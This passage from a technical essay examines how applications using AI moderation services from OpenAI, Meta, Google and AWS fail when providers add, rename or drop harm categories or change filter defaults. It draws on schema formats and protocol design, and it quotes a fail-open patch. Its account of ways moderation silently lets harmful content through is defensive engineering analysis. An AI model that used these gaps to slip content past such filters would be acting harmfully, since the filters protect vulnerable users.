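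This combination can also occur when everything is working correctly. The service gets it when a student insults a classmate, for example, because it is set to ignore harassment. To find unknown categories, it has to compare the overall flag with all thirteen known categories, including the six it ignores. If the flag is true and all thirteen are false, OpenAI has probably flagged the message for a category the service doesn't recognize. The check takes little work, but it misses a new category that appears together with a known one. A sextortion message that OpenAI also flagged as `sexual` would pass the check, and the service would block a victim's request for help as obscene.

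Renaming can produce the same contradiction. Llama Stack once translated Llama Guard's codes into OpenAI's category names and raised an error if any of OpenAI's thirteen names was missing from a response. Meta's *minor fix* removed both the translation and the error. Meta said it would return the provider's categories unchanged to comply with the policies for its Llama models, and accepted that the response would no longer be compatible with OpenAI's. An application that still looked for `violence` and treated a missing category as false would now get false for a violent message, even though the overall flag would still be true.

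Of the three integration styles, only acting on the overall flag reliably keeps working without new code when a provider adds a category. A threshold can also keep working if it applies to every category. *OpenAI Moderation*, from the documentation for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, describes an integration whose rules don't depend on category names. It rejects a message if OpenAI flags it or if the highest score in any category is above a threshold, 0.5 by default.

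This is too blunt for the homework service, as is any rule based only on the overall flag. The service could keep its named rules and add one that messages a reviewer when the overall flag is true but every known category is false. The blackmailed student would then have to wait for a person, which is slower than getting a crisis message but better than getting an answer from a language model that received no warning.

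### In the database and the dashboard

Even if a reviewer handles the message correctly, the record of it can lose the new category. Suppose the homework service stores one row per message, with a true or false column for each category. Code that fills only the existing columns leaves a flagged message with thirteen false values. Code that creates the row from the names in the response will try to write to a column that doesn't exist, and the database will reject the whole row, leaving the service with no record of the message. If the same code saves the row before it alerts the reviewer, the alert may fail too.

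Some services store the category name in a single column that accepts only listed values. When a new name arrives, MySQL rejects the row in strict mode, and otherwise stores an empty string and issues a warning. Adding a column for the complete response avoids this, because staff can later count a category they didn't know about at the time. Mozilla.ai's integration stores the full response for each message alongside its verdict.

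People monitoring a dashboard can miss the loss. If a provider renames a category, the line for the old name drops to zero, which somebody may notice. If the provider adds a category, the chart has no line for it and looks the same as before.

Comparing the category counts with the total number of flagged messages doesn't help much either, because one message can belong to several categories. Suppose the service has 200 flagged messages in a week, and its dashboard shows 130 for violence, 60 for sexual content and 50 for self-harm. These add up to 240, so there is no visible shortfall even if 15 of the 200 messages were flagged only for sextortion, a category the program doesn't recognize. A separate count of flagged messages with no known category would show 15 instead of the usual zero.

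### When the program stops instead

A program can also crash when it receives a value it doesn't recognise. This happened to a chatbot that used Google's Gemini models on a website built with Drupal, a content management system. Gemini returns each answer with a finish reason, a short code for why the model stopped generating. The site's PHP client library converted these codes with an enum, a closed list of permitted values. When Gemini returned `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL`, which was not on the list, the library raised an error and the chatbot stopped working. Drupal's developers later closed the issue because they had updated the library.

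`UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL` is not a harm category, but Gemini uses the same field to report that it stopped an answer for safety reasons, so a new safety code would have caused the same error. The code used PHP's `from` function, which raises an error for an unknown value. PHP's `tryFrom` returns null instead, which would have kept the chatbot running, but a new safety code could then have gone unnoticed unless the developer also handled the null.

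Crashes of this kind can be hard to reproduce when a classifier returns only the categories it has found, as Llama Guard does. Harmless messages produce no category codes, so they pass through normally. The program fails only when a message fits the new category, so a quick test with everyday text would not reveal the problem. If the surrounding code catches the error and carries on, as Agno's guardrail does, the harmful message may still get through.

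Another Drupal case shows how repairing a crash can remove protection. After the Drupal user dudeweb moved a site to a new server, the site could no longer create content that relied on an "automator", a Drupal feature that fills in fields with AI. The PHP client for OpenAI had tried to read a list of moderation results and got null instead. The client has about 41.6 million installs, according to *openai-php / client*, its page on Packagist, the main registry of PHP software.

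dudeweb posted replacement code for the moderation check and attributed it to OpenAI, probably meaning ChatGPT. The code still raises an error if the site exceeds OpenAI's rate limit or its quota. If the response has an unexpected structure, however, the code logs a warning and lets the content through. A comment above this part calls it a "HARD SAFETY CHECK", and a comment inside it reads "Log and silently allow (fail-open, NOT fail-hard)". dudeweb reported that it seemed to work and asked whether the developers would include a change in an update.

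It is unclear why the code would have helped, since the original error occurred inside the client library and the new check runs only after the library returns a response. The code catches exceptions from the library, but not this error, which PHP puts in a separate class. Another user, nodles, fixed the same error by updating the client library. That suggests the library was outdated, but neither user established why the results were missing, and the cause may have been unrelated to any change at OpenAI.

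The patch is still a realistic example of what integrators do under pressure. A site that can't publish anything is an urgent problem, and letting content through gets it publishing again in minutes. The only sign that the site has stopped moderating is then a warning in the log, which somebody has to read for it to help.

### Client libraries that keep unknown values

Some client libraries keep an unknown value readable without stopping the program. OpenAI's *Class ModerationModel* documents how its Java library does this for the names of moderation models. When the library is older than the API and receives a name it doesn't recognise, the method `value()` returns `_UNKNOWN`, and the integrator can still read the original text. Wherever the integrator would prefer an error, they can call `known()` instead.

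OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies through one API, has a similar feature in its TypeScript library. Its `Moderation` type has two recognised values, "auto" and "low", and the library keeps any other text and labels it `Unrecognized`. Both examples handle values other than harm categories, but a moderation library could use the same technique for its categories, particularly if it returns them as a list of names or codes.

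OpenAI's harm categories are separate fields, so an unknown one is an extra field rather than an extra value. The Java sample in OpenAI's moderation guide shows how to read an extra field. It requests a moderation result together with a generated answer, then reads the result through `_additionalProperties()`, a method that returns any response fields the library doesn't define. An integrator could look for new categories the same way if the library also offers this method for the categories object. OpenAI's Go library records whether each field was present in the response, so a program can tell a category that came back false from one that was missing.

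The integrator still has to write code that acts on the unknown values the library preserves. With OpenAI's Java library, that means adding a branch for `_UNKNOWN` wherever the program chooses an action. A traditional Java `switch` statement with no such branch and no default does nothing when it receives the value, so the policy layer drops what the library preserved.

The guide's Go and Java samples stop with an error when a response contains a type of moderation result they don't recognise. The JavaScript sample checks only whether the result's type is "error", and otherwise reads the overall flag. If OpenAI introduced another result type without that flag, JavaScript would return `undefined`, which counts as false in a condition, so an application that had copied the sample would treat the content as harmless.

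OpenAI has already added one result type elsewhere, `csam_moderation`, for its separate classifier of child abuse images. The JavaScript sample is safe from this addition because the type has an overall flag and OpenAI does not offer the classifier for moderation alongside generated answers. Integrators who use the sample can prepare for other new types by accepting only `moderation_result` and raising an error for everything else, as the Java version does.

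## Rules for unknown values from data formats and internet protocols

Designers of data formats and internet protocols can almost never update every program at once, so they have decades of experience with the problem that `sextortion` causes for the homework service, in which an old program receives a value its developers had never heard of. Most of their rules aim to keep programs running, but a moderated application must also stop harmful content.

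### Which side upgrades first

A schema formally describes a message, including its fields, their types and sometimes their permitted values. Companies that pass data between many programs often keep schemas in a registry, which compares each new version with the previous one and rejects changes that break a chosen rule. Confluent, which makes data-streaming software, offers three main rules in its registry. With a moderation API, the provider writes the data and the integrator reads it.

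| Compatibility | What it guarantees | Who upgrades first |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | New readers can read old data | Readers |
| Forward | Old readers can read new data | Writers |
| Full | Both | Either |

Readers can upgrade first only if the change is backward compatible, because they will still receive data from old writers for a while. Writers can upgrade first only if the change is forward compatible, because old readers will receive new data.

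The provider of a hosted moderation API upgrades first, whether or not its customers are ready, so integrators need forward compatibility. Confluent's registry checks backward compatibility by default, partly so that programs can reread old messages. Confluent also considers forward compatibility harder to work with, because it requires anticipating future changes. A moderation provider that relied on the default check would confirm that updated customers can read old responses, but not that existing customers can read new ones.

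Stored records need the opposite guarantee. If the homework service updates its dashboard and wants to chart two years of saved responses, the new dashboard has to read old data. The default check would not be enough even here, because it compares only neighbouring versions. Confluent calls the stricter check against every earlier version "transitive".

Suppose OpenAI adds `sextortion` as another true or false field. In JSON, the text format that most web APIs use, the effect depends on whether the reader's schema is open or closed. An open schema permits unlisted fields, so the change is forward compatible and the old reader keeps working. The new field is "simply dropped", in Confluent's words. Confluent's example is a user's favourite colour, which an old program can do without, but a harm category may be the only reason to act on the message. A closed schema rejects unlisted fields, so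 an old reader that enforces it stops with an error.

Removing a category involves a similar choice. New readers can still read old data because they ignore the extra field, but old readers need a default value for the field missing from new data. If the default is false, the removal counts as forward compatible, but the integrator's rule for that category never fires again. If there is no default, the removal fails the compatibility check.

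In both cases, the registry accepts the version in which the harm signal is lost without an error and rejects the one that fails visibly. This is reasonable for a tool meant to prevent crashes, but integrators shouldn't assume that "compatible" means "still protected".

### How Protocol Buffers and Avro read an unknown value

Some classifiers return a category as a value, like Llama Guard's codes, and data formats usually represent these values with an enum.

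Protocol Buffers, or Protobuf, is Google's format for exchanging data between programs. It gives each name in an enum a number and normally sends only the number. Protobuf's *Feature Settings for Editions* describes two ways to handle a number the enum doesn't define. An open enum puts the unknown number in the field itself, while a closed enum leaves the field unset and stores the number separately with any other unrecognised data. Enums are closed by default in the older proto2 version and open in proto3 and the 2023 and 2024 editions.

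Suppose a classifier returned its verdict with this enum:

```
enum Verdict {
  SAFE = 0;
  SEXUAL = 1;
  VIOLENCE = 2;
  SELF_HARM = 3;
}
```

The provider then adds `SEXTORTION = 4`, and an integrator with the old list receives a 4. If the enum is closed, the program treats the verdict as unset and uses the default value. Protobuf's *Proto Best Practices* says the default is the first value on the list unless the developer has chosen another. The first value here is `SAFE`, so the program reports sextortion as safe.

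An open enum avoids this mistake. In C++ and Go, the program gets the number 4. In Java, it gets a special value for unrecognised entries and can look up the number separately. The policy layer still needs a rule for unrecognised numbers.

Sending enum names as JSON text instead of numbers can bring the mistake back. A Protobuf JSON parser should reject unknown fields by default, but developers can often turn this off. Go's parser has an option that ignores unknown fields and unknown enum names. A Rust library on Docs.rs has an option that silently replaces an unknown name with value 0, which in this example is `SAFE`. If the classifier returns a list of harms, the Rust option skips the unknown entry, so a message flagged only for sextortion would come back with an empty list.

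Protobuf's remedy is to reserve the first value, numbered 0, for "unspecified" and give it no other meaning. `SAFE` would then be 1, and a program could return it only if the classifier had sent it. This helps only if the policy layer treats "unspecified" as a missing verdict. Code that blocks `SEXUAL`, reviews `VIOLENCE` and allows everything else would still let the message through.

Protobuf also has a rule that would have prevented Llama Guard's renumbering. A developer who deletes an enum value should mark its number as reserved, and the Protobuf compiler then reports an error if anyone tries to reuse it. Protobuf's *Language Guide (proto 3)* gives a similar rule for field numbers. It notes that developers sometimes renumber fields to tidy their order, and it lists a parsing error as the best outcome of reusing a number, with worse outcomes including corrupted data and leaked personal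 information.

Avro, another widely used data format, lets the reader choose what an unknown value becomes. According to Apache Avro's specification, a reader that meets an unlisted symbol uses the default in its own enum, and raises an error if it has none. The homework service could therefore protect itself without any help from the provider:

```
{"type": "enum", "name": "Harm",
 "symbols": ["UNKNOWN_HARM", "SEXUAL", "VIOLENCE", "SELF_HARM"],
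 "default": "UNKNOWN_HARM"}
```

`SEXTORTION` would become `UNKNOWN_HARM`, which the policy layer can send to a reviewer. The application would no longer see the original name, so the service should also keep the raw response. A field can have its own default too, but Avro uses it only when the field is missing, so a developer who set the field's default but not the enum's would still get an error for `SEXTORTION`.

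Avro added the default for unknown enum values in version 1.9.0. The request that led to it, Apache Avro's *use default to allow old readers to specify default enum value*, said that nobody could add an enum value and keep old readers working. Libraries don't necessarily follow the written rule, though. In Apache Avro's *Using enum with default symbol, cannot parse future value*, a user of version 1.11.1 of the Python library reported that the default did not work. An integrator who relies on the default should test it with an invented symbol.

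### Four protocols with different answers

X.509 certificates help a browser check that it has reached the right website. They can carry extensions, and the issuer marks each one as critical or non-critical. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) requires software to reject a certificate if it contains a critical extension that the software doesn't recognise, but allows the software to ignore an unrecognised non-critical extension.

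A moderation provider could do the same by marking `sextortion` as critical, so that every integrator without a rule for it would hold the message. It could leave a category for mild swearing unmarked. The provider, which knows what each new category means, would then make the decision. However, it would have to introduce the mark before any category needed it, since an old client would ignore an unfamiliar mark just as it would an unfamiliar category. It would also have to use the mark sparingly, because marking everything critical would soon fill its customers' review queues. Cooper urges caution with critical extensions because they can make a certificate unusable in general settings.

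In HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request web pages, each response has a three-digit status code. The first digit gives the code's class, such as 4 for a problem with the request and 5 for a problem on the server. A client that doesn't recognise a code must treat it as the general code of the same class, so it treats an unfamiliar 499 as 400.

An application that applied HTTP's rule to harm categories would treat an unknown `violence/threats` as `violence`. The homework service would then send it to a reviewer, which is probably right. But the result depends on the category's name and the parent's rule. If OpenAI called the new category `sexual/extortion`, the service would block the blackmailed student's message because it blocks `sexual`, and if OpenAI called it `sextortion`, there would be no parent to fall back to. HTTP's rule works well because each code includes its class and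 never moves to another. Harm categories don't always work this way, since Rekognition moved explosions from one parent to another and Llama Guard's codes have no classes.

Browsers use Google Safe Browsing to check for dangerous websites. Google's documentation for version 5 warns that new threat types and attributes may appear at any time. If a detail of a match contains a threat type or attribute that the client doesn't recognise, the client must disregard that detail.

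The instruction to ignore the whole detail makes sense because some attributes limit what the client should do. One, for example, means the client should not act on the match. A browser that ignored only this attribute and kept the threat type could warn people away from a site when Google had not intended a warning. The instruction applies only to that detail, so a known threat type in another detail still counts. Llama Stack went further when it reported a whole message as safe because one of its codes was unknown.

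If the homework service copied Safe Browsing, it would send the sextortion message to the language model. That would make sense only if the provider used new categories for trials and told customers not to act on them yet.

The fourth rule is meant to stop clients from becoming intolerant of unknown values. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves meaningless values for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Programs may send these values to check that others handle unknown values correctly. An earlier draft, *Applying GREASE to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2019), explains that correct programs ignore the values and carry on. Faulty programs fail, which reveals the mistake before it spreads.

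A moderation provider could add an invented category such as `reserved-41` to some of its responses. This needs more care than in TLS, where ignoring an invented value is correct. If the provider set invented categories to true in live traffic, integrators would learn to ignore unknown harms, the habit they most need to avoid. The provider could more safely set them to false in live traffic, which tests only whether the client library can read the response, and to true in a test environment, where integrators can check that their rules hold the message.

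### The dispute over tolerant readers

These differences reflect an old argument about how forgiving a program should be. The Internet Protocol specification that Jon Postel edited in 1980 advised programs to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they receive. The specification's stated reason was that people might interpret it differently. Engineers call this advice Postel's principle, or the robustness principle. A later version went further and recommended silently discarding faulty input when in doubt.

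Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, object to silently tolerating unexpected input, because the sender's mistake goes unreported and other programs come to depend on it. Some TLS servers, for example, used to drop the connection if the last extension in a client's opening message was empty. Enough people ran those servers that every client had to avoid ending on an empty extension, although the specification allowed it. There is still a good case for tolerance, because specifications always have gaps and a protocol that people can use early is worth more than a perfect one that arrives late. Thomson and Schinazi accept both points and agree that programs should survive defects and attacks.

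Thomson and Schinazi distinguish new features from faulty input. If a protocol specifies in advance what to do with an unknown element, the element becomes "entirely expected", and designers can add features knowing how old programs will react. X.509 and Safe Browsing give opposite instructions for unknown elements, but both specify them in advance. If a moderation provider publishes a list of categories without saying how to treat an unlisted one, each integrator has to guess.

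Thomson and Schinazi also limit their advice to software that people can update. A homework service can update its server in an afternoon, but a school may leave an old version of the service's app on its tablets for years. The service would therefore do better to keep its policy layer on the server.

Networks use BGP to tell one another which routes they can offer. Its specification required a network to reset the whole connection after an invalid update. Many operators found this too drastic and treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard adopted a precise version of that practice. This suggests that when a moderation client receives an unknown harm category, it should hold only the affected message and keep moderating the rest.

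Much of the disagreement goes away if the integrator separates reading a response from deciding what to do with the content. The client library can be liberal and accept any category name, while the policy layer can be strict and not treat a message as safe merely because its harm category is unknown. The Rust client that discarded unknown fields was liberal at both stages, and the Drupal chatbot that crashed was strict when reading the response.

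### When to hold an unknown category

Being strict has a cost, so an integrator needs a way to decide between failing open and failing closed. Let *p* be the probability that a message is harmful in a way the service would want to act on, *M* the cost of missing that harm, and *H* the cost of holding a message for review. If a reviewer would prevent the harm, the service should hold the message when:

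*p* × *M* > *H*

Suppose a reviewer at the homework service takes three minutes per message and costs £20 an hour, so each review costs £1. The company puts the cost of the student's wait at another £1, so *H* is £2. It puts the cost of missing a case of blackmail or self-harm at £500, and guesses that 30% of messages flagged only for an unknown category will need action. The expected cost of letting one through is 0.3 × £500, or £150, which is more than *H*, so the service should hold it.

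All these numbers are invented, and £500 is an uncomfortable price to put on a child's distress, but the company doesn't need an exact figure. If *p* is 30%, holding is better whenever a missed case costs more than £6.67, and if *M* is £500, holding is better whenever *p* is above 0.4%.

The same rule can lead to a different decision during an OpenAI outage, when no result arrives. The decision must then rest on how common harm is in general. At the 0.04% rate of self-harm that Markov and colleagues found, the expected cost of letting a message through would be 0.0004 × £500, or £0.20, which is less than the £2 cost of holding it. The service would therefore fail open during an outage, but fail closed for an unknown category. If the assumed cost of a missed case were above £5,000, it would fail closed in both situations. The calculation counts only self-harm, so including other harms would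 lower the £5,000 threshold.

Reviewers rarely prevent all the harm, because they may arrive too late. The service could also hold the message for review and immediately show a general notice with helpline numbers and advice to talk to a trusted adult. Suppose review alone prevents 80% of the harm, while review with the notice prevents 95% and costs £0.50 more, mainly because the notice confuses some students.

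| Action | Immediate cost | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the message through | £0 | £150 | £150 |
| Hold it for a reviewer | £2 | 20% of £150 = £30 | £32 |
| Hold it and show the notice | £2.50 | 5% of £150 = £7.50 | £10 |

The best response to an unknown category may therefore be gentler than blocking, as well as safer than doing nothing.

Holding can also be the wrong choice. If OpenAI added a category for academic cheating, it might flag thousands of ordinary homework questions. With *p* at 0.1%, the expected cost of letting one through would be £0.50, so the service should let it through. A full queue would also raise *H* for everybody, because students in real danger would wait behind students who wanted an essay written.

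On the day a new category first appears, the program has no way to determine whether it covers sextortion or cheating. It should hold the first messages in that category and alert a developer, who can read the provider's definition and write a rule for it. Working out the right rule from the held messages alone would be slow. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if reviewers check *n* random messages and find no harm, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To establish that the rate is below the 0.4% threshold, they would have to check 750 messages and find no harm in any of them, which would cost £1,500.

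### Adding the new form before removing the old

An integrator needs fewer emergency rules if the provider changes categories in stages. The usual method is to add the new form beside the old one, move all the readers to it, and only then remove the old form. Protobuf's *ProtoJSON Format* gives exact steps for renaming an enum value:

1. Add the new name below the old one, with the same number. Programs can now read both names but still write the old one.
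2. After every program has that version, swap the two names. Programs now write the new name and still read both.
3. Delete the old name once every program has been updated and no stored data needs it.

The wait before each step matters because, as Protobuf's best-practice guide notes, clients and servers never update at exactly the same time, and an operator may have to roll one of them back.

A company can follow these steps for its own programs, but a moderation provider can't update its customers' code. Protobuf's language guide advises companies that publish a schema outside their organisation against changes that are safe only with a carefully managed rollout. The provider can instead return both the old and new labels for a while. For example, AWS could have returned "Explicit Nudity" and "Explicit" as top-level labels for the same photograph until customers had rewritten their filters.

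How well this works depends on the type of change. If a category is renamed, the provider only needs to return the same value under both names. If a category is split, the provider can keep the old category and set it to true whenever any of the new ones is true. Merged categories are harder, because "Drugs" can't be recreated from "Drugs & Tobacco", so the classifier would have to keep detecting the two separately. A redefined category should get a new name, since one name can't have two meanings in the same response.

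The provider also has trouble knowing when to remove the old form, because it can see which model a customer requests but not which fields the customer's code reads. A customer that calls the API a million times a day might still rely on the old name without the provider knowing.

Integrators can use the same method in their own code. Before switching to a version that renames `violence`, the homework service should make its rule accept either name. It should remove the old name only when it no longer expects to go back to the previous version. During the overlap, it must count a message with both names only once, or its dashboard will double-count violence. An overlap doesn't work for reused codes. A rule that accepted both meanings of S10 would send crisis messages in response to racist abuse, so the rule must also check the model version.

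Keeping the service's own categories separate from the provider's also helps. Protobuf's best-practice guide recommends different message types for an API and for long-term storage, even if they start out almost identical, with a layer of code that translates between them. With this separation, when the provider renames a category, the service has to update the translation but can leave its rules and old records as they are.

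### Changes that pass every schema check

All these rules depend on a difference that a program can detect, such as a new name, a missing field or an unfamiliar number. They don't work when a provider changes what a category means but keeps its name.

Avro's specification allows a schema to include a written description of each field, but Avro ignores these descriptions when it compares schemas. It also removes them before it calculates a schema's fingerprint, the short code that identifies it. If a provider defined `hate` in a description and later narrowed the definition, the fingerprint would stay the same, and an integrator that used fingerprints to detect changes would miss the change.

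Scores have the same problem. A schema can require a score to be a number, or even a number between 0 and 1, but 0.8 remains valid after a retrained model starts giving that score to milder content. Even a new scale can pass in Avro, which lets a reader that expects a decimal number accept a whole number. A change like Microsoft's, from scores between 0 and 1 to severity levels of 0, 2, 4 and 6, would therefore count as forward compatible.

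Llama Guard's renumbering would probably pass as well. A schema for version 2 would list the codes S1 to S11, and one for version 3 would list S1 to S14. A program comparing the two lists would detect only the three codes Meta added at the end, even though seven of the first eleven now stand for a different harm.

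## Missing settings, zero scores and changed defaults

A score of 0 passes every schema check and looks reassuring. But software often stores the same 0, false or null in four different situations: the classifier checked for the harm and found none, the classifier never checked for that category, somebody switched the filter off, or the moderation step failed.

| Did moderation run? | Was the filter on? | Did the classifier check this category? | State | What the policy layer should do |
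|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, and found nothing | Checked and absent | Let the content through |
| Yes | Yes | No | Not assessed | Run another check, or decide as in an outage |
| Yes | No | No | Filter switched off | Let the content through only if the integrator chose this setting; otherwise alert a developer |
| No | Either | No | Moderation failed | Retry, then hold or allow the content under the rule for outages |

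When a provider does not assess a category, the integrator has no evidence of whether a particular message contains that harm. It has to decide based on how common the harm is in general, as it does when no result arrives.

### Zeros and errors from OpenAI

When a request contains only images, OpenAI returns a score of 0 for every category that its model checks only in text. The photographed note about a classmate therefore scores 0 for harassment, and only the empty list in `category_applied_input_types` shows that the model did not check for it.

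If the student adds the caption "look at this", the list is no longer empty. It contains "text", because the classifier has checked the caption, but the note in the photograph is still unchecked. The policy layer should therefore compare the list with what it sent:

```
def state(result, category, sent_types):
    if result is missing or result.type == "error":
        return FAILED
    if result.categories[category] is true:
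        return PRESENT
    for t in sent_types:
        if t not in result.applied_types[category]:
            return NOT_ASSESSED
    return ABSENT
```

The code reads the flag before the list, so a harmful caption still counts when the picture is unchecked. If the result is `NOT_ASSESSED`, the homework service could extract the writing from the photograph and submit it as text.

These zeros also distort records. Suppose students send 600 text messages and 400 photographs in a week, and OpenAI flags 12 of the messages for harassment. That is 2% of the items the classifier checked, but a dashboard that counts every item shows 1.2%. If students send 900 photographs the next week and nothing else changes, the dashboard shows 0.8%, and harassment seems to have fallen by a third.

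Storing null for "not assessed" and 0 for "absent" would help, but an integrator can't assume that providers do the same. In the sample outputs in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the Python program prints `None` as the severity score for three categories that Google's classifier had rated negligible. The Go program prints 0 in a similar case. This is probably because the API leaves out zeros and each library fills in the missing value differently. Google's `None` can therefore mean "checked and absent", while OpenAI's 0 can mean "not assessed", so the service has to translate each provider's values separately.

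A failed check can be just as hard to notice. Developers can ask OpenAI to generate an answer and return moderation results with it, one for the student's message and one for the answer. If either check fails, an error object replaces the scores. The model still generates the answer, and code that treats a missing flag as false would show it. It is better to send the text to OpenAI's free moderation endpoint before displaying anything.

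If the service streams the answer word by word, it receives the scores only after the model has finished, so a student could read a harmful answer before then. Combined moderation also does not assess some material, including the names and descriptions of any tools the model can use.

### Gemini's changing categories

Filters for Google's Gemini models can also be off. The integrator sends a threshold for each harm category with its request, and Google blocks prompts or answers that reach it. If the integrator leaves out a category, Google applies a default.

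Google's *Safety settings* lists six categories for PaLM, the earlier family of models: derogatory, toxic, sexual, violent, medical and dangerous. When Google launched the Gemini API on 13 December 2023, it replaced them with four: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit and dangerous content. Google mentioned the different categories in one line near the end of that day's release notes.

Google reused some of the old definitions under different names.

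| Definition | PaLM | Gemini API, 2024 and 2025 | Google Cloud, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or harmful comments about identity or protected attributes | Derogatory | Harassment | Hate speech |
| Rude, disrespectful or profane content | Toxic | Hate speech | No category with this definition |

Google has since changed the Gemini API's definitions too. Hate speech now means content that promotes violence or incites hatred because of certain attributes, and harassment means abuse, threats or bullying. An integrator who set a strict harassment threshold in 2024 to stop racist insults would now want a strict threshold for hate speech as well. Swearing no longer has an obvious category. Integrators can't tell from the definitions alone whether the classifier changed with them.

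In August 2024, developers noticed a fifth category, civic integrity, in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models. They noted in the forum thread *New safety category "civic integrity"?* that it was undocumented, that the API did not return it yet and that it seemed to be available only for experimental models. Google released the filter, which covered election-related queries, on 24 September.

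Some client libraries took months to catch up. On 10 October, TomToms55 (2024) asked in *HARM_CATEGORY_CIVIC_INTEGRITY* for Google's Python client to support the category. A month later, another user, kripper, complained that Gemini was blocking every prompt with the word "negro", Spanish for black, as in "Río Negro". kripper suspected the fifth filter was responsible, having switched off the four older ones but being unable to switch off the fifth from Python.

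A maintainer, MarkDaoust, agreed that the client needed fixing but thought the blocking was a separate problem. Gemini also has filters that developers can't adjust, and the response would have listed civic integrity if that filter had been responsible. *feat(enums.ts): add HARM_CATEGORY_CIVIC_INTEGRITY* (2025) added the category to Google's JavaScript client on 26 February 2025, five months after the category's release. The JavaScript client's list of thresholds still had no "Off".

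Naming a category that the server doesn't accept can cause it to reject the whole request. Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, got 400 errors from Gemini because the fifth safety setting in their requests named a category outside the five that Google accepted. The error message listed those five without identifying the rejected one. In the thread *How to avoid refusals in Gemini API requests?*, one user called the error a false positive because their code should not have triggered any filter. Another got the same key to work in a different editor, which suggests that the fault was in Cursor's request.

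A developer could probably cause the same error by choosing an old category. Google's Python library still includes the PaLM categories, so it would accept a threshold for the old violence category, but that category was not among the five listed in the error message.

Google added a deprecation notice for the civic integrity category to its `google-ai-generativelanguage` Python library on 20 October 2025, according to a copy of the release notes (NewReleases, *github googleapis/google-cloud-python google-ai-generativelanguage-v0.9.0*, 2025). Google recommends `enable_enhanced_civic_answers` instead, a setting for generating answers rather than a harm category. The next day, Google added the jailbreak category to its newer Python client (NewReleases, *pypi google-genai 1.46.0*, 2025).

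Integrators had trouble learning about these changes. In *Inconsistent behavior of HARM_CATEGORY_CIVIC_INTEGRITY in the documentation*, Ystone pointed out that the Python library marked the category as deprecated while Google's guide did not. Someone replied that they would check with the engineers, but two weeks later somebody was still asking for an update. Google's release notes for the Gemini API mention the launch of the civic integrity filter but not its deprecation or the jailbreak category.

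The guide still lists five categories, as it did in 2025, but jailbreak has replaced civic integrity. An integrator who set all five in 2025 would have no setting for jailbreaks today, so Google would apply its default.

### From "Block some" to "Off"

Gemini rates the probability that content is harmful as negligible, low, medium or high. The "Block few" setting blocks only content rated high, "Block some" also blocks medium, and "Block most" also blocks low. The default has moved steadily towards blocking less.

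| Period | Default when the integrator sets no value |
|---|---|
| PaLM | Block most for derogatory and toxic content, Block some for the other four categories |
| Mid-2024 | Block some for all four categories |
| September 2024, for the `-002` versions of Gemini 1.5 | No adjustable filters |
| 2025 | Block none for newer stable models and Block some for others, with separate defaults for civic integrity |
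| October 2026 | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later |

Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced Google's September change in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*. They said developers could then choose the configuration that best suited their application.

Integrators could lose the filters without choosing the new version. On the day of the announcement, Google moved the alias `gemini-1.5-flash-latest` to the `-002` model. On 21 November, it moved the plain name `gemini-1.5-flash` to that model too. Google listed both moves in its release notes but didn't mention the changed default there.

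Suppose the homework service had used `gemini-1.5-flash` to write its answers and had never set a threshold. Until November, Google would have blocked an answer with a medium probability of being sexually explicit. After that, Google would have let such an answer through without returning an error, even if the service's code had not changed.

Developers who read the documentation could still have misunderstood the default, because the documentation was inconsistent. In 2025, Google's guide listed "Block none" as the default for newer stable models, but elsewhere it described the default settings as blocking content with a medium or higher probability of harm. Google Cloud's current page lists `OFF` as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but its instructions for direct web requests still mark `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` as the default.

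For some models, the 2025 guide listed "Block most" as the default for civic integrity only in AI Studio. An integrator testing there could see an election question blocked and wrongly expect the finished application to block it too.

In its Gemini guide, as in its earlier PaLM guide, Google tells developers to adjust the safety settings only if their application consistently requires it. A developer who followed this advice in mid-2024 had four working filters, but following it with a current model leaves all the adjustable filters off.

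### Google's reason for the default

The current version of Google's *Safety settings* attributes the default to "the model's inherent safety" and says the model's ordinary behaviour covers most uses. Gemini is trained to avoid harmful answers, and Google blocks some material, such as content that endangers children, whatever the settings. An extra filter can also stop harmless answers. The software developer Simon Willison called the 2024 change "welcome".

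The argument is reasonable for many applications but weaker for a service used by teenagers. Google Cloud describes the filters as working independently of the model, as part of a layered defence against jailbreaks. If the filters are off and a student gets past the model's own training, no adjustable filter can stop the answer. An integrator who never set a value may not know that the filters are off.

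The model's own refusals also give the service less information, because a refusal is ordinary text with no harm category or score. The service therefore can't easily count refusals or send particular kinds to a reviewer.

### When "Off" hides the scores

`OFF` and `BLOCK_NONE` both let everything through, but on Google Cloud `BLOCK_NONE` still returns safety scores for monitoring, while `OFF` returns no safety metadata.

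Suppose the homework service asks Google not to block anything and sends answers with a high harassment score to a reviewer. If the setting changes to `OFF`, the list of ratings is empty, so code that loops over it does nothing and the dashboard shows no harassment. An alarm for categories that stop receiving scores could catch this, but a person looking at the chart might conclude that the answers had improved.

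Google Cloud doesn't let every customer use `BLOCK_NONE` with stable models. A service without access could choose `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, which should still return scores, though Google would then block the most clearly harmful answers itself. The service could also run a separate classifier.

Google Cloud also has a default method for applying a threshold. The probability method considers only how likely the content is to be harmful. The severity method also considers how serious the harm would be, and blocks content if either likelihood or seriousness reaches the threshold. According to Google Cloud, the default is probability for models older than Gemini 1.5 and severity for later ones.

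In one of Google Cloud's sample responses, hate speech is rated negligible in probability and low in severity. With the threshold at `BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE`, the hate speech filter would allow that response under the old default method and block it under the new one. The Google Cloud console always uses probability alone, so a threshold that works well there may block more in the application.

### When a block looks like an error

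Google launched a newer interface, the Interactions API, on 11 December 2025. In the older interface, a blocked answer arrives as a normal response with the finish reason `SAFETY` and a rating for each category. In the newer one, the request fails with an HTTP 400 error and one of these codes:

| Error code | What Google blocked |
|---|---|
| `safety` | The prompt or the answer, through a safety filter |
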